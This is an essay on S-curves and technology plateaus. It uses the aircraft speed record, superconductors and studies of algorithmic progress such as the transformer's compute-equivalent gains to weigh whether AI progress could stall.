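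Devendra Sahal had described a similar process in *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981), but without promising continuous growth. He used the term "technological guidepost", which TheoryHub's *Technological guidepost* defines as a basic design that charts the course of later innovation, much like a paradigm. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) explains that progress stops when engineers have reached the best possible version of a design, and restarts when somebody introduces a new guidepost. The theory doesn't require the new guidepost to be ready when progress on the old one stops.

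AI Impacts also looked at how long such gaps last. Its 11 data series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. The plateaus ranged from five to 53 years and made up about 45% of the time covered. For example, lasers raised the record for the intensity of artificial light ten-billionfold in 16 years, and then progress stopped for 19. The record bridge span barely increased for 45 years after 1937. On these figures, a stall of a decade or two would be quite ordinary.

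The sample has weaknesses, though. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and took its series from Sahal's book and from its own earlier study of sudden jumps in technology, which may have favoured technologies that progressed unevenly. Not every plateau came from a missing idea. Several coincided with the Second World War, when researchers had other priorities, and cheap fuel may have reduced the incentive to build more efficient tractors. The counts also can't show how often a new paradigm arrives late, because two paradigms with a smooth handover between them look like a single period of progress.

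Ayres thought that the gaps come from barriers in the laws of nature and the properties of materials. He did not consider breakthroughs random, but he wrote that their exact timing is "undoubtedly very difficult to predict". After the hydrogen bomb, most scientists assumed that a fusion power plant would not be much harder to build than a fission one. Then they discovered previously unknown instabilities in hot plasma, and the expected date kept receding. The transistor, by contrast, came surprisingly quickly. Bell Laboratories began looking for a low-power switch around 1940, and by 1948 a team of three had done most of the work. In 1987, Ayres wrote that progress in computer chess had slowed and that nobody was predicting any more when machines would catch up with the best players, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion ten years later.

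The missing piece may also come from another field. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that navigators needed a clock that kept time at sea. The eventual solution, a spring-wound chronometer, needed good spring steel, which was hard to make until a new process arrived in the 1740s. Hiring more clockmakers would not have shortened that wait much. Progress can also continue unnoticed during a gap. Large-scale steelmaking needs a furnace at about 1,540°C, so raising the temperature from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little to industry, while going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth a great deal. Someone who measured only steel output would have seen a stall and then a sudden breakthrough, even though furnaces had been improving the whole time.

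### Adding the curves

The effect of a late paradigm is easiest to see by adding the curves. Suppose four paradigms have ceilings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with inflection points in years 0, 10, 20 and 30. Each follows the logistic function, with x in years. Because each ceiling is ten times the last, adding the curves gives nearly the same result as letting each paradigm replace the one before.

Each curve repeats the one before it, ten years later and at ten times the height, so the total of an endless series of such curves would grow exactly tenfold per decade. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the total would wave around a straight line. Someone who measured it only once every ten years would see a straight line and might conclude that a single steady process was at work.

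The last column of this table shows what happens if the fourth paradigm comes 15 years late.

| Year | Total, all four curves on time | Total, fourth curve 15 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 61 | 61 |
| 25 | 117 | 110 |
| 30 | 611 | 111 |
| 35 | 1,104 | 111 |
| 40 | 1,111 | 118 |
| 45 | 1,111 | 611 |
| 50 | 1,111 | 1,104 |

Until year 20 the two histories are practically identical, so even a forecaster with perfect data on total performance could not tell them apart. Then one grows tenfold in the next decade, while the other gains less than 1% between years 25 and 35. The stall adds 15 years to the schedule, exactly as long as the new paradigm was delayed. Once that paradigm arrives, growth is as fast as it would have been without the delay, so a long flat stretch does not mean that progress afterwards will be slow.

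A delay matters less if a later paradigm doesn't depend on the delayed one. For example, a fifth curve with a ceiling of 10,000 might arrive on time, with its inflection point in year 40. The total would start to climb again around year 35 and reach about 5,100 by year 40, compared with 6,100 if nothing had been late, so the stall would be much shorter. But if each paradigm has to build on the last, as integrated circuits had to build on transistors, one delay pushes back everything after it.

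### Multiplying the curves

Some advances work together instead of replacing each other. Kurzweil pointed out that better ways of wiring chips and of organising their calculations each multiply a computer's speed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They treat a model's ability as the underlying model's ability multiplied by the reasoning skill that developers train into it. They admit that multiplication is a critical assumption that still needs much more testing.

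Their main mathematical result concerns k logistic curves whose inflection points lie a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Ge and colleagues prove that if α is at least 2, the product goes through three phases. Before x = 0, it grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx). From x = 0 to x = kα, it keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate, because one curve after another levels off. From x = kα onwards, it stays between 1/4 and 1, so it can grow at most fourfold from there.

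The middle phase is the interesting one. There the product is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), and the growth rate of that expression is k − x/α. This is about the number of curves that have not yet reached their inflection points. With three curves spaced four units apart, the results are:

| x | f(x) | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | |
| 4 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 81,000-fold |
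| 8 | 0.0088 | 2,900-fold |
| 12 | 0.49 | 56-fold |
| 16 | 0.98 | 2-fold |

A logistic curve far below its ceiling grows about 55-fold in four units of time. The product of two such curves grows about 3,000-fold, and the product of three grows about 163,000-fold. The first step in the table is only half the three-curve figure because one of the curves is already slowing down. Each time a curve levels off, the product's growth per step falls by a factor of roughly 55. After x = 16, the product can grow by less than 2% more.

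Three curves therefore don't look like steady growth for long, but a larger number can. If there were 30 curves and three levelled off, the growth rate would fall only from 30 to 27, and anyone who saw just that stretch could easily mistake it for exponential growth. Growth would still plateau eventually, but there would be almost nothing in the data to show when.

But the plateau follows from Ge and colleagues' decision to fix the number of curves, k, in advance. Once all the curves have flattened, their product must flatten too. Adding a fourth curve with its inflection point at x = 16 would raise growth in the last step of the table from twofold to 56-fold, and if new curves kept coming, growth would never end. The theorem shows what happens if breakthroughs stop, but it isn't evidence that they will.

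The fourth curve would also make each earlier step about 55 times larger, even though nobody would have invented the technology yet. This is because a logistic curve grows fastest in percentage terms at the very beginning, when its value is close to zero. For the same reason, the theorem's product doesn't flatten when a curve is late. If the third inflection point moves from x = 12 to x = 20, the product still grows at least 28-fold in every step up to x = 20.

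Ge and colleagues avoid this problem when they fit their model to AI data, where reasoning contributes a factor of one plus a multiple of its own curve. A technology that does not exist yet then multiplies the total by one, leaving it unchanged. For example, a factor of 1 + 9σ rises from one to ten. If such factors arrive every ten years, the total grows tenfold per decade. If one is 15 years late, the total stays flat for an extra 15 years, as with added curves. Unlike with added curves, a later factor can't make up for the missing one. The total can start growing again without it, but will remain at a tenth of what it would have been until the late technology arrives.

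### Will the next curve arrive in time?

Both sides like the stack of S-curves because whoever uses it has to supply the dates and ceilings. Sceptics emphasise that somebody has to make the breakthrough behind each new curve. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast of exponential growth in AI's time horizon as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, and they object that there is "no guarantee" of this, though they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. This is a reasonable point about the burden of proof, because a forecaster who extends a smooth trend across several paradigms is predicting inventions, even without mentioning any.

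Optimists reply that the next curve has so far arrived. They add that lists of limits are misleading, because people can see the limits of existing methods but can't list the methods nobody has invented. Kurzweil, for example, expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and proposed several successors, including nanotube circuits, optical computing and DNA computing. None of those three has replaced the silicon chip, but computing has kept getting cheaper, as he expected.

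The more paradigm changes a field has gone through without a stall, the stronger the evidence that the next one will be smooth. Suppose refinements keep each paradigm improving for ten years, and its successor arrives at random, on average seven years after the same starting point. The chance that a successor arrives too late is then e^(−10/7), or about 24%. Even so, a field would get through four handovers in a row without a stall about a third of the time. The four smooth handovers in Kurzweil's history of computing are therefore weak evidence that the fifth will be smooth. If a stall did begin, the remaining wait for a successor would still average seven years.

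New technologies probably don't arrive that randomly, which supports the optimists' case for steady growth. Companies usually work on a replacement before the old technology reaches its limits. Nylon tyre cord was already better than rayon while rayon's makers were spending their last $25 million on it, and polyester was improving rapidly as nylon approached its own limits. Tyres would have kept improving without a noticeable stall. Falling returns on an old method also give researchers a reason to try something else. That makes a timely successor more likely where alternatives are already partly developed, but fusion shows that even a well-funded search with a clear goal can take decades longer than expected.

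How steady progress looks also depends on which technologies are chosen as examples. Computing is one of the most successful technologies in history, and Sood and colleagues found that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not carry over to other markets. Someone who extended the trend in light intensity in 1976, after the laser's first 16 years, would have been wrong for the next 19. Sceptics can also pick examples that suit their view, and their favourite is aircraft speed.

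## Why did transport stop getting faster, and does the comparison hold?

The official speed record for aircraft rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, and nobody has beaten it in the past fifty years. People who expect AI research to stall cite this record because aviation had money, talent and decades of success when speeds stopped rising. Whether AI research could stall in the same way depends on why aircraft stopped getting faster.

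### Which records stopped, and when

Piston engines and propellers produced the first gains in aircraft speed, but a propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound. The piston-engine speed record has risen only 13% since 1939. Jet engines took over after the Second World War, and the overall record more than tripled in twenty years.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
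|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 429 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

The SR-71 Blackbird was an American spy plane. Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew one along a straight 25-kilometre course at 3.3 times the speed of sound, according to *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from FAI, which certifies aviation records. Their record still stood in October 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Vrátí se SR-71 Blackbird do vzduchu?*.

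Percentage growth in the air speed record slowed long before it stopped. The record doubled about every eight years between 1906 and 1939, and about every eleven years between 1945 and 1965. Over the next eleven years, it rose by 6% instead of doubling again. But measured in kilometres per hour, progress sped up until 1965, because jets added about 120 km/h a year, compared with 22 for propeller aircraft.

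Other speed records levelled off at different dates. The X-15, an American rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, more than twice the SR-71's 1976 record. It belongs in another category because it had a rocket engine and could not take off by itself, so a B-52 bomber carried it into the air (Centrum.cz, *Šéf NASA promítl obrys stroje, který vypadá jako nový Blackbird*). In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at about 39,900 km/h, and no crew has gone much faster since. NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with an engine that took its oxygen from the air. The plateau that began in 1976 is therefore specific to crewed jets.

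The top speed available to airline passengers has fallen. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and flew at about 2,180 km/h, more than twice the speed of other airliners. It retired in 2003 without a successor.

An official record also depends on whether anyone tries to break it. According to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*, several pilots flew the SR-71 faster than its official record, but not during record attempts. Joersz told the magazine that "the records weren't a big deal at the time".

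### Stine's extrapolation

In 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, tried to predict how fast people would soon travel. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from his article of that year, starts with a person walking at 4 mph in 30,000 BC. Stine then plotted the speeds of horses, ships, trains and aircraft. He noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind always took over, so the combined curve rose faster than an exponential. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", which would mean passing the speed of light before then.

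A curve can reach infinity on a definite date if its doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Stine admitted he had no idea how anyone would build such a vehicle, but he inferred from the curve alone that "a true scientific breakthrough of major importance must be in the offing".

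The curve had worked for eight years when Stine published his forecast, but it failed almost immediately afterward. According to Stine, writing after the event, US Air Force officers drew the curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957, which is when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Stine also expected a person to reach orbit in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin did so that April.

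Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, called the curves "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". The history of horses and trains doesn't make a faster-than-light engine any more likely. Broderick added that a spacecraft near the speed of light would need a colossal amount of energy. Stine supplied that energy with a second bad extrapolation, in which by 1981 each person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. When Broderick (1996) asked him about his predictions, Stine didn't back down and said that science fiction was still too conservative.

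Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, was kinder to Stine. He called the speed forecast deeply flawed, but he thought Stine's forecast that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, might turn out to be largely accurate if nanotechnology succeeded quickly. He also credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power. Stine thought engineers might build a computer with four billion circuits, his figure for the human brain, by 1970, but single chips didn't reach four billion transistors until the early 2010s. Still, computing power is the only one of Stine's curves that kept climbing steeply, and AI depends on it.

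The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that the difference arises because the technologies that improve exponentially are mostly based on information, while those based on energy, such as transport, solar power and batteries, improve much more slowly. His *Plateau of Progress* discusses a chart by George Whitesides, then the head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, in which the top speed of human vehicles rises for two centuries and then goes flat. Whitesides noted that vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed, but Kelly bet against it.

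If Kelly is right, aircraft are a poor guide to AI, but his division isn't clear-cut. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) recounts how forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, and it kept growing at the same rate. His example measures how much solar power people installed, which isn't quite what Kelly meant, but it is hard to call solar a slow technology today. AI also falls on both sides of the division, because the software is information and the data centres need enormous amounts of electricity.

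### Heat and the limits of the engine

According to Alexander, aircraft speeds plateaued because the last technology, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h and there was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. In his account, propellers and turbojets had also reached their limits, but each gave way to something better. The engineering record supports his claim about insufficient will better than his claim about technological limits.

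The physical problem is heat. A fast aircraft compresses the air in front of it, and compression makes air hot. If T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, air that the aircraft brings to a stop reaches the temperature:

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

At the height of the SR-71's record flight, the air is normally at about 221 kelvins, or −52°C. The formula then gives these results.

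| Mach number | Temperature of the stopped air | Comparable aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −20°C | Ordinary airliner |
| 2 | 125°C | Concorde |
| 3.3 | 429°C | SR-71 on its record flight |
| 4 | 655°C | None with a crew and a jet engine |

Ordinary aluminium alloys lose their strength above about 150°C, according to Centrum.cz's *Nejslavnější americký špionážní letoun by bez pomoci Moskvy nikdy nevzlétl*. The formula gives that temperature at a little over Mach 2, so Concorde flew about as fast as an aluminium airliner could. Lockheed made 93% of the SR-71's airframe from titanium, which is expensive and very hard to machine. The fuselage grew by 5 to 10 centimetres as it heated up in flight.

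The engines set a lower limit than the airframe. 19FortyFive's *The SR-71 Blackbird's Real Speed Limit Was 427°C at the Compressor Face* explains that Pratt & Whitney would not guarantee its engines if the air at the front of the compressor was hotter than 427°C. That is almost exactly the temperature in the table for Mach 3.3. In The National Interest's *The SR-71 Blackbird Could Hit Mach 3.49 (But There Is a Catch)*, the pilot David Peters said that the aircraft could reach Mach 3.49 on a cold enough day. By the formula, the outside air would have to be about −69°C to keep the air at the compressor within the 427°C limit. Peters put the absolute limit at around Mach 3.55, where the shock wave at the engine's inlet moves out of position.

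Alexander is right that the last record-holder, the SR-71, relied heavily on the ramjet effect, but ramjets could go faster. A ramjet has no compressor, because its own forward speed forces air into the engine and compresses it. The SR-71's engine worked partly in this way. At Mach 3.2, about 80% of its thrust came from the inlet and the ejector at the back, and 19FortyFive describes it as a hybrid of turbojet and ramjet. But the temperature limit applied to the compressor, which a pure ramjet does not have. Lockheed's X-7, an uncrewed ramjet, had already passed Mach 4 in the 1950s. The SR-71's airframe could also go beyond its known top speed with new engines, according to *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026).

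When the record stopped rising in 1976, engineers had already flown people at twice that speed and knew of engines that could go faster than the SR-71's, but they had no customer for a faster jet. This weakens the aircraft precedent, because the argument for an AI stall is that researchers might lack a necessary idea.

But part of the problem looks like a missing idea. Nobody has publicly shown a crewed aircraft that can take off from a runway, accelerate to Mach 6 and land again. Such an aircraft would need one engine system that works at every speed in that range. Lockheed Martin's 2013 concept for one, the SR-72, would combine a turbine with a scramjet, a type of ramjet in which the air stays supersonic as it passes through the engine. According to Centrum.cz, American industry has worked on this combination for more than ten years.

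### Fuel, noise and satellites

Each increase in speed saves less time than the last. London and New York are about 5,550 kilometres apart, so a flight at 900 km/h takes roughly six hours. Doubling the speed saves three hours, doubling it again saves an hour and a half, and a third doubling saves about 45 minutes, which is less time than travellers spend getting to the airport and through it.

Costs, by contrast, rise with speed. In air of a given density, drag rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft needs about four times the energy per kilometre to go twice as fast. Aircraft avoid much of this by flying higher, where the air is thin, but shock waves add more drag at supersonic speeds. Concorde had about 100 seats and burned more fuel per hour than a jumbo jet with four times as many. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, just before Concorde entered service, and only two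 airlines bought it.

Noise removed most of the remaining market for supersonic airliners. A supersonic aircraft makes a loud boom that people hear all along its path, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban. NASA is testing a quieter design, the X-59, which it says first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026. AVweb's *NASA to Announce New X-Plane This Weekend* reports that the X-59 has since reached Mach 1.53. The ban helps explain what happened to supersonic airliners, but not the jet speed record, because it never applied to military aircraft.

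Air forces lost interest for another reason. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 in 1998, officially because it cost too much to run, and by then satellites and drones had taken over some of its work. A spy satellite in low orbit travels at about 27,000 km/h, nearly eight times as fast as the SR-71. In a sense, the next S-curve did arrive, but it doesn't appear on a chart of aircraft speed. A chart of how well governments could photograph each other's territory would probably show no plateau in 1976.

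Research priorities may have prolonged the plateau. In Dir.bg's *НАСА ще представи нов експериментален самолет*, Tim Conners, an engineer who worked on NASA's SR-71 programme, says that funders neglected speeds from Mach 2 to Mach 4 for years because they wanted hypersonic aircraft, which fly above Mach 5. He says that about 15 years earlier, people would have ignored a proposal for something that flew at Mach 3.5. A field can spend heavily on a distant leap and neglect improvements that it already knows how to make.

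After the SR-71 stopped flying, some of the ability to fly that fast was lost. Nobody makes its special fuel any more, its ground equipment is gone, and most of the people who knew the aircraft have retired or died. *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026) describes reports that NASA had moved its last SR-71 indoors and was exploring whether it could fly again. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later said that they were just cleaning it. According to Centrum.cz, returning to the speeds of 1976 would take almost as much work as a new programme. AI should keep its gains more easily, because a company can store a trained model and run it again years later.

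### Were aircraft unusual?

Plateaus are common in other technologies, but most were shorter than the one in transport speed. AI Impacts picked out 18 plateaus by eye, averaging 21 years, from 11 data series that did not include aircraft speed.

The plateaus vary widely around the average. Half lasted 17 years or less, and four lasted only five years. The 18 plateaus include two periods when the energy of particle accelerators kept rising, but more slowly. Leaving them out raises the average to 22 years. At least three plateaus were also still going on when the data ended, so the true average must be higher.

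Two of the series concern transport. The land-speed record was nearly flat for 12 years from 1909, for 24 years from 1939 and for 27 years from 1970, a total of nearly two-thirds of the century that the data cover. In 1947, for example, the British driver John Cobb raised the record by about 7%, but such a gain is easy to miss on a chart that covers a hundred years. The altitude record for crewed flight did not rise for 16 years from 1935, or from 1970 until at least 2023, when AI Impacts published the survey.

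Superconductors are probably a better precedent for the stall argument than aircraft. A superconductor carries electric current without loss, but only when it is cold enough, and physicists have long wanted one that works at room temperature. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose rapidly and then stayed the same for 27 years from 1988. A lack of demand can't explain the stall, since a room-temperature superconductor would be extremely valuable. The materials that broke the record work only under enormous pressure, so they still did not meet the practical need.

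Unlike transport speeds, the record energy of particle accelerators continued to rise from 1930 to 2010, partly because governments kept paying for bigger machines. Large budgets can evidently keep some technologies improving for a long time, and the leading AI companies are spending on a scale that few fields have matched. It is less clear that money can do this when a field needs a material or method that nobody has discovered yet.

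### Birds and the biological level

According to the stall argument, AI will level off near the ability of skilled people, but aircraft did not level off near the speed of birds. The fastest measured dive by a peregrine falcon was about 390 km/h. An ordinary airliner flies at twice that speed, and the SR-71's record is nine times that speed. Level flight might be a fairer comparison. A common swift reaches about 112 km/h in level flight, and the SR-71's record is more than thirty times that.

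The aircraft speed record passed the swift's speed in 1911 and the falcon's in 1923 without any unusual change, and it kept rising for another five decades. Engineers were not copying birds by then, so their limits came from metals, fuel and customers rather than from how fast birds fly.

Kruel answered this kind of comparison by arguing that artificial flight had never come close to birds or insects in energy efficiency and manoeuvrability, so it was not clearly above the natural level. Even someone with a perfect design for everything in an artificial dragonfly except how it flies, he argued, could not build one that flew better than real dragonflies. He admitted that a Boeing 747 freighter can take off at almost double its empty weight, while a harpy eagle lifts a little over three-quarters of its own weight. But the eagle can snatch its cargo from a mountainside or out of the water.

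A commenter replied that size makes this comparison unfair. Doubling every dimension of a structure makes it eight times as heavy but only four times as strong, because strength depends on cross-sectional area. It is therefore harder for a large machine to lift things than for a small animal, however well the machine is designed.

Kruel's point about energy also depends on the measure. In level flight, the energy needed to carry one kilogram for one kilometre is:

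E = 9.8 kJ / (R × η)

Here R is the ratio of lift to drag and η is the share of the energy in fuel or food that becomes useful work. For a modern airliner, R is around 18 and η around 0.35, which gives about 1.6 kJ. For a medium-sized flapping bird, R might be 10 and η 0.2, which gives about 4.9 kJ. These are rough figures, and an albatross soaring on the wind uses far less energy than a flapping bird. But by this measure airliners are now more efficient than many birds. Kruel is still right about manoeuvrability, since no aircraft can match a swallow that catches insects in flight and lands under the eaves of a barn.

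The comparison therefore depends on whether research ability is more like speed or more like manoeuvrability. Aircraft became useful without matching birds at everything, because passengers and air forces cared mainly about distance, load and speed. Gaps in ability may matter more in AI research. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that attempted two unpublished research questions did all the engineering but never fundamentally changed course, which is closer to a failure of manoeuvrability. If automated researchers stayed weak at changing direction, they could be far faster than people and still not find the next paradigm.

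### Which of these causes could stop AI?

The most obvious difference from transport is that a better AI model can help develop its successor, which a faster aircraft cannot do. The strength of this feedback is disputed. Aviation also gives a small reason for caution, because extra design power doesn't end a plateau if nobody wants to pay for the result. Engineers can now use computers to simulate the airflow around a design before anyone builds it, which gives them far more design power than the SR-71's engineers had in the early 1960s, but the jet speed record still stands.

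Demand for intelligence is less likely to run out than demand for speed. Flight time can't fall below zero, but a more capable AI system can take on work that earlier systems could not do at all. Many customers will still eventually have as much intelligence as they need. An office that uses AI to sort invoices gains little from a model that can prove new theorems, and might prefer a cheaper one, just as airlines preferred the jumbo jet to Concorde. OpenAI already offers a cheaper option of this kind, the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol. If most revenue came from such customers, companies might put more effort into lowering prices and less into making models more capable.

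That would probably slow research on the most advanced AI rather than stop it, because AI companies want better models to speed up their own work, and governments want them for defence and intelligence. Air forces likewise wanted ever faster aircraft, until satellites and missiles did the job better. More intelligent AI has no obvious substitute of this kind, unless large numbers of cheap human-level systems turn out to be good enough for nearly everything.

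Cost is a more plausible cause of a stall. If each new model needs many times the compute of the last, the next one may cost more than investors will pay. Airlines faced the same problem with fuel, but computing power, unlike jet fuel, keeps getting cheaper. If a much better model would cost ten times what a company can afford, and the price of compute halves every two years, the company could afford it after a little over three halvings, or less than seven years. That would be a long stall for AI, but short compared with the one in aircraft speed.

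Chips and electricity are physical limits, like heat in the engine, that money alone may not remove quickly. Bengio and colleagues did not expect either to force a halt before 2030. They said little about the years after that, when new power stations and chip factories might take longer to build than the models that need them. Neither shortage is as strict as the 427°C limit, because a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips. If the supply of compute stopped growing, progress would depend more on new ideas, and the argument for a stall would be stronger.

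The sonic-boom ban is a useful model for AI regulation. The US government left supersonic aircraft legal but removed their most profitable routes because sonic booms harmed people on the ground, and the commercial case collapsed. A government worried about cyberattacks could similarly restrict the sale of advanced AI without banning research. Companies might then keep developing models for their own use, so public products could stall while progress continued in the laboratories. Aviation had a similar gap, with the SR-71 flying much faster than the airliners of its time. To hold back the best AI systems worldwide, such rules would need to cover several countries.

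AI companies can also choose to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models in November, despite the executives' joint call for a slowdown. A longer pause would require the leading companies to trust one another, since each could gain by continuing while the others waited. Aircraft speeds levelled off without such an agreement, because airlines and air forces separately decided that more speed was not worth the price.

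## Has AI advanced through a few breakthroughs or through more compute?

The history of AI research, with its own breakthroughs and slumps, is more relevant evidence than the history of aircraft. One interpretation is that a handful of ideas made the rest of AI's progress possible, so AI could stall whenever the next one is late. The other is that companies got better results mostly by using more compute, and could keep doing so.

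### The landmark ideas

Seven ideas cover most of the path to today's language models. Scott Alexander lists all of them except backpropagation in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

| Date | Idea | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Programs could learn simple rules from examples, so nobody had to write the rules by hand |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers | Learned programs could capture patterns that a single layer can't represent, such as "one or the other, but not both" |
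| 1986 | Backpropagation | Researchers had an efficient way to adjust every setting in a layered network |
| About 2010 | Deep learning | Networks with many layers, trained on graphics chips, learned to recognise images and speech well enough for everyday products |
| 2017 | The transformer | Networks could process all the words of a passage at once, so developers could train much larger ones on much more text |
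| 2022 | Learning from human feedback | Developers could turn a program that merely continues a text into an assistant that follows instructions |
| 2024 | Trained reasoning | Models learned to work through hard problems in steps, so extra compute at the time of use brought better answers |

The dates in this list are partly a matter of choice. Researchers were already training AI on human feedback in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made the method famous. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind trained reasoning, is decades old. The list also can't show how much of the progress came from the ideas and how much from their users' growing budgets.

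### Did progress stop during the AI winters?

AI has been through two long slumps in funding and interest, the "AI winters", usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. They look like flat stretches between S-curves, and some people who expect a stall cite them as precedents, but it is not clear that the machines stopped improving during them.

Computer chess kept improving through the AI winters. In 1977, in the middle of the first winter, the program Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open against human players. In 1988, during the second, Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, beat a grandmaster in a tournament. The ratings of chess programs show no obvious slowdown during the second winter either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out only one break in those ratings, a jump upwards in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier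 rate.

But chess is a favourable case, because the programs of that time won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so a faster computer made them stronger even without new ideas. Researchers had backpropagation for training neural networks by 1986, but apart from a few uses, such as reading handwritten cheques, the networks achieved little commercially until fast graphics chips and large collections of images became available around 2010. This looks like a stall of more than 20 years, but nearly the reverse of the one the argument predicts, because researchers already had a central idea and were mainly short of compute and data.

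Better methods would have helped as well. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that he cut its error rate by 60% with modern training techniques, without making the network bigger.

### Two estimates of what the transformer was worth

Ho and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute newer models needed to predict text equally well. The compute needed halved about every eight months (uncertainty range roughly 5 to 14 months). If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

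In this account the transformer was important but not exceptional. Ho and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, meaning that it needed about a seventh of the compute of other designs to reach the same performance. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They found no sign that progress slowed after the transformer appeared, so the field's most famous breakthrough seems to have been one large advance in a fairly steady series. But they cautioned that they had not observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their data, and that some improvements might only work well at large scale.

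In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain through experiments. They began with ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a system, or restore an older version of it, to see how much worse the system gets. They tested changes made to transformers since 2017, such as new ways to represent word order. Most had a compute-equivalent gain below two.

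The comparison with older networks was also disappointing at first. Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. At small scale, a modern transformer with all the tested improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements evidently overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76 and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

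Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared the designs at different sizes. They found that the transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, which means that its advantage grows with the amount of compute. For each design, they fitted the formula:

reducible error = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, A is a constant, and the reducible error is the part of a model's prediction error that a better model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the transformer's reducible error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. This difference compounds, so each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, its efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one.

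The other scale-dependent change is a better way to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, their rule made the model about 5.4 times larger and used only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The older rule becomes severely inefficient when developers train with large amounts of compute.

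Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, typical of notable models in 2023. They measured each gain's share on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply each other.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing of data and model size | 3.7-fold | 16% |
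| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, and one of them mostly corrects an earlier mistake. The total still falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

The 352-fold and 7.2-fold figures for the transformer are less contradictory than they look. Ho and colleagues used a statistical model that gave the transformer nearly the same gain at any scale, 6.6-fold with a compute budget of 10²² calculations and 7.2-fold with one of 10²⁵. Budgets grew every year, so if the transformer's advantage grew with them, the model would probably have counted the extra gain as general progress over time, which can make one increasingly useful idea look like a steady series of new ones.

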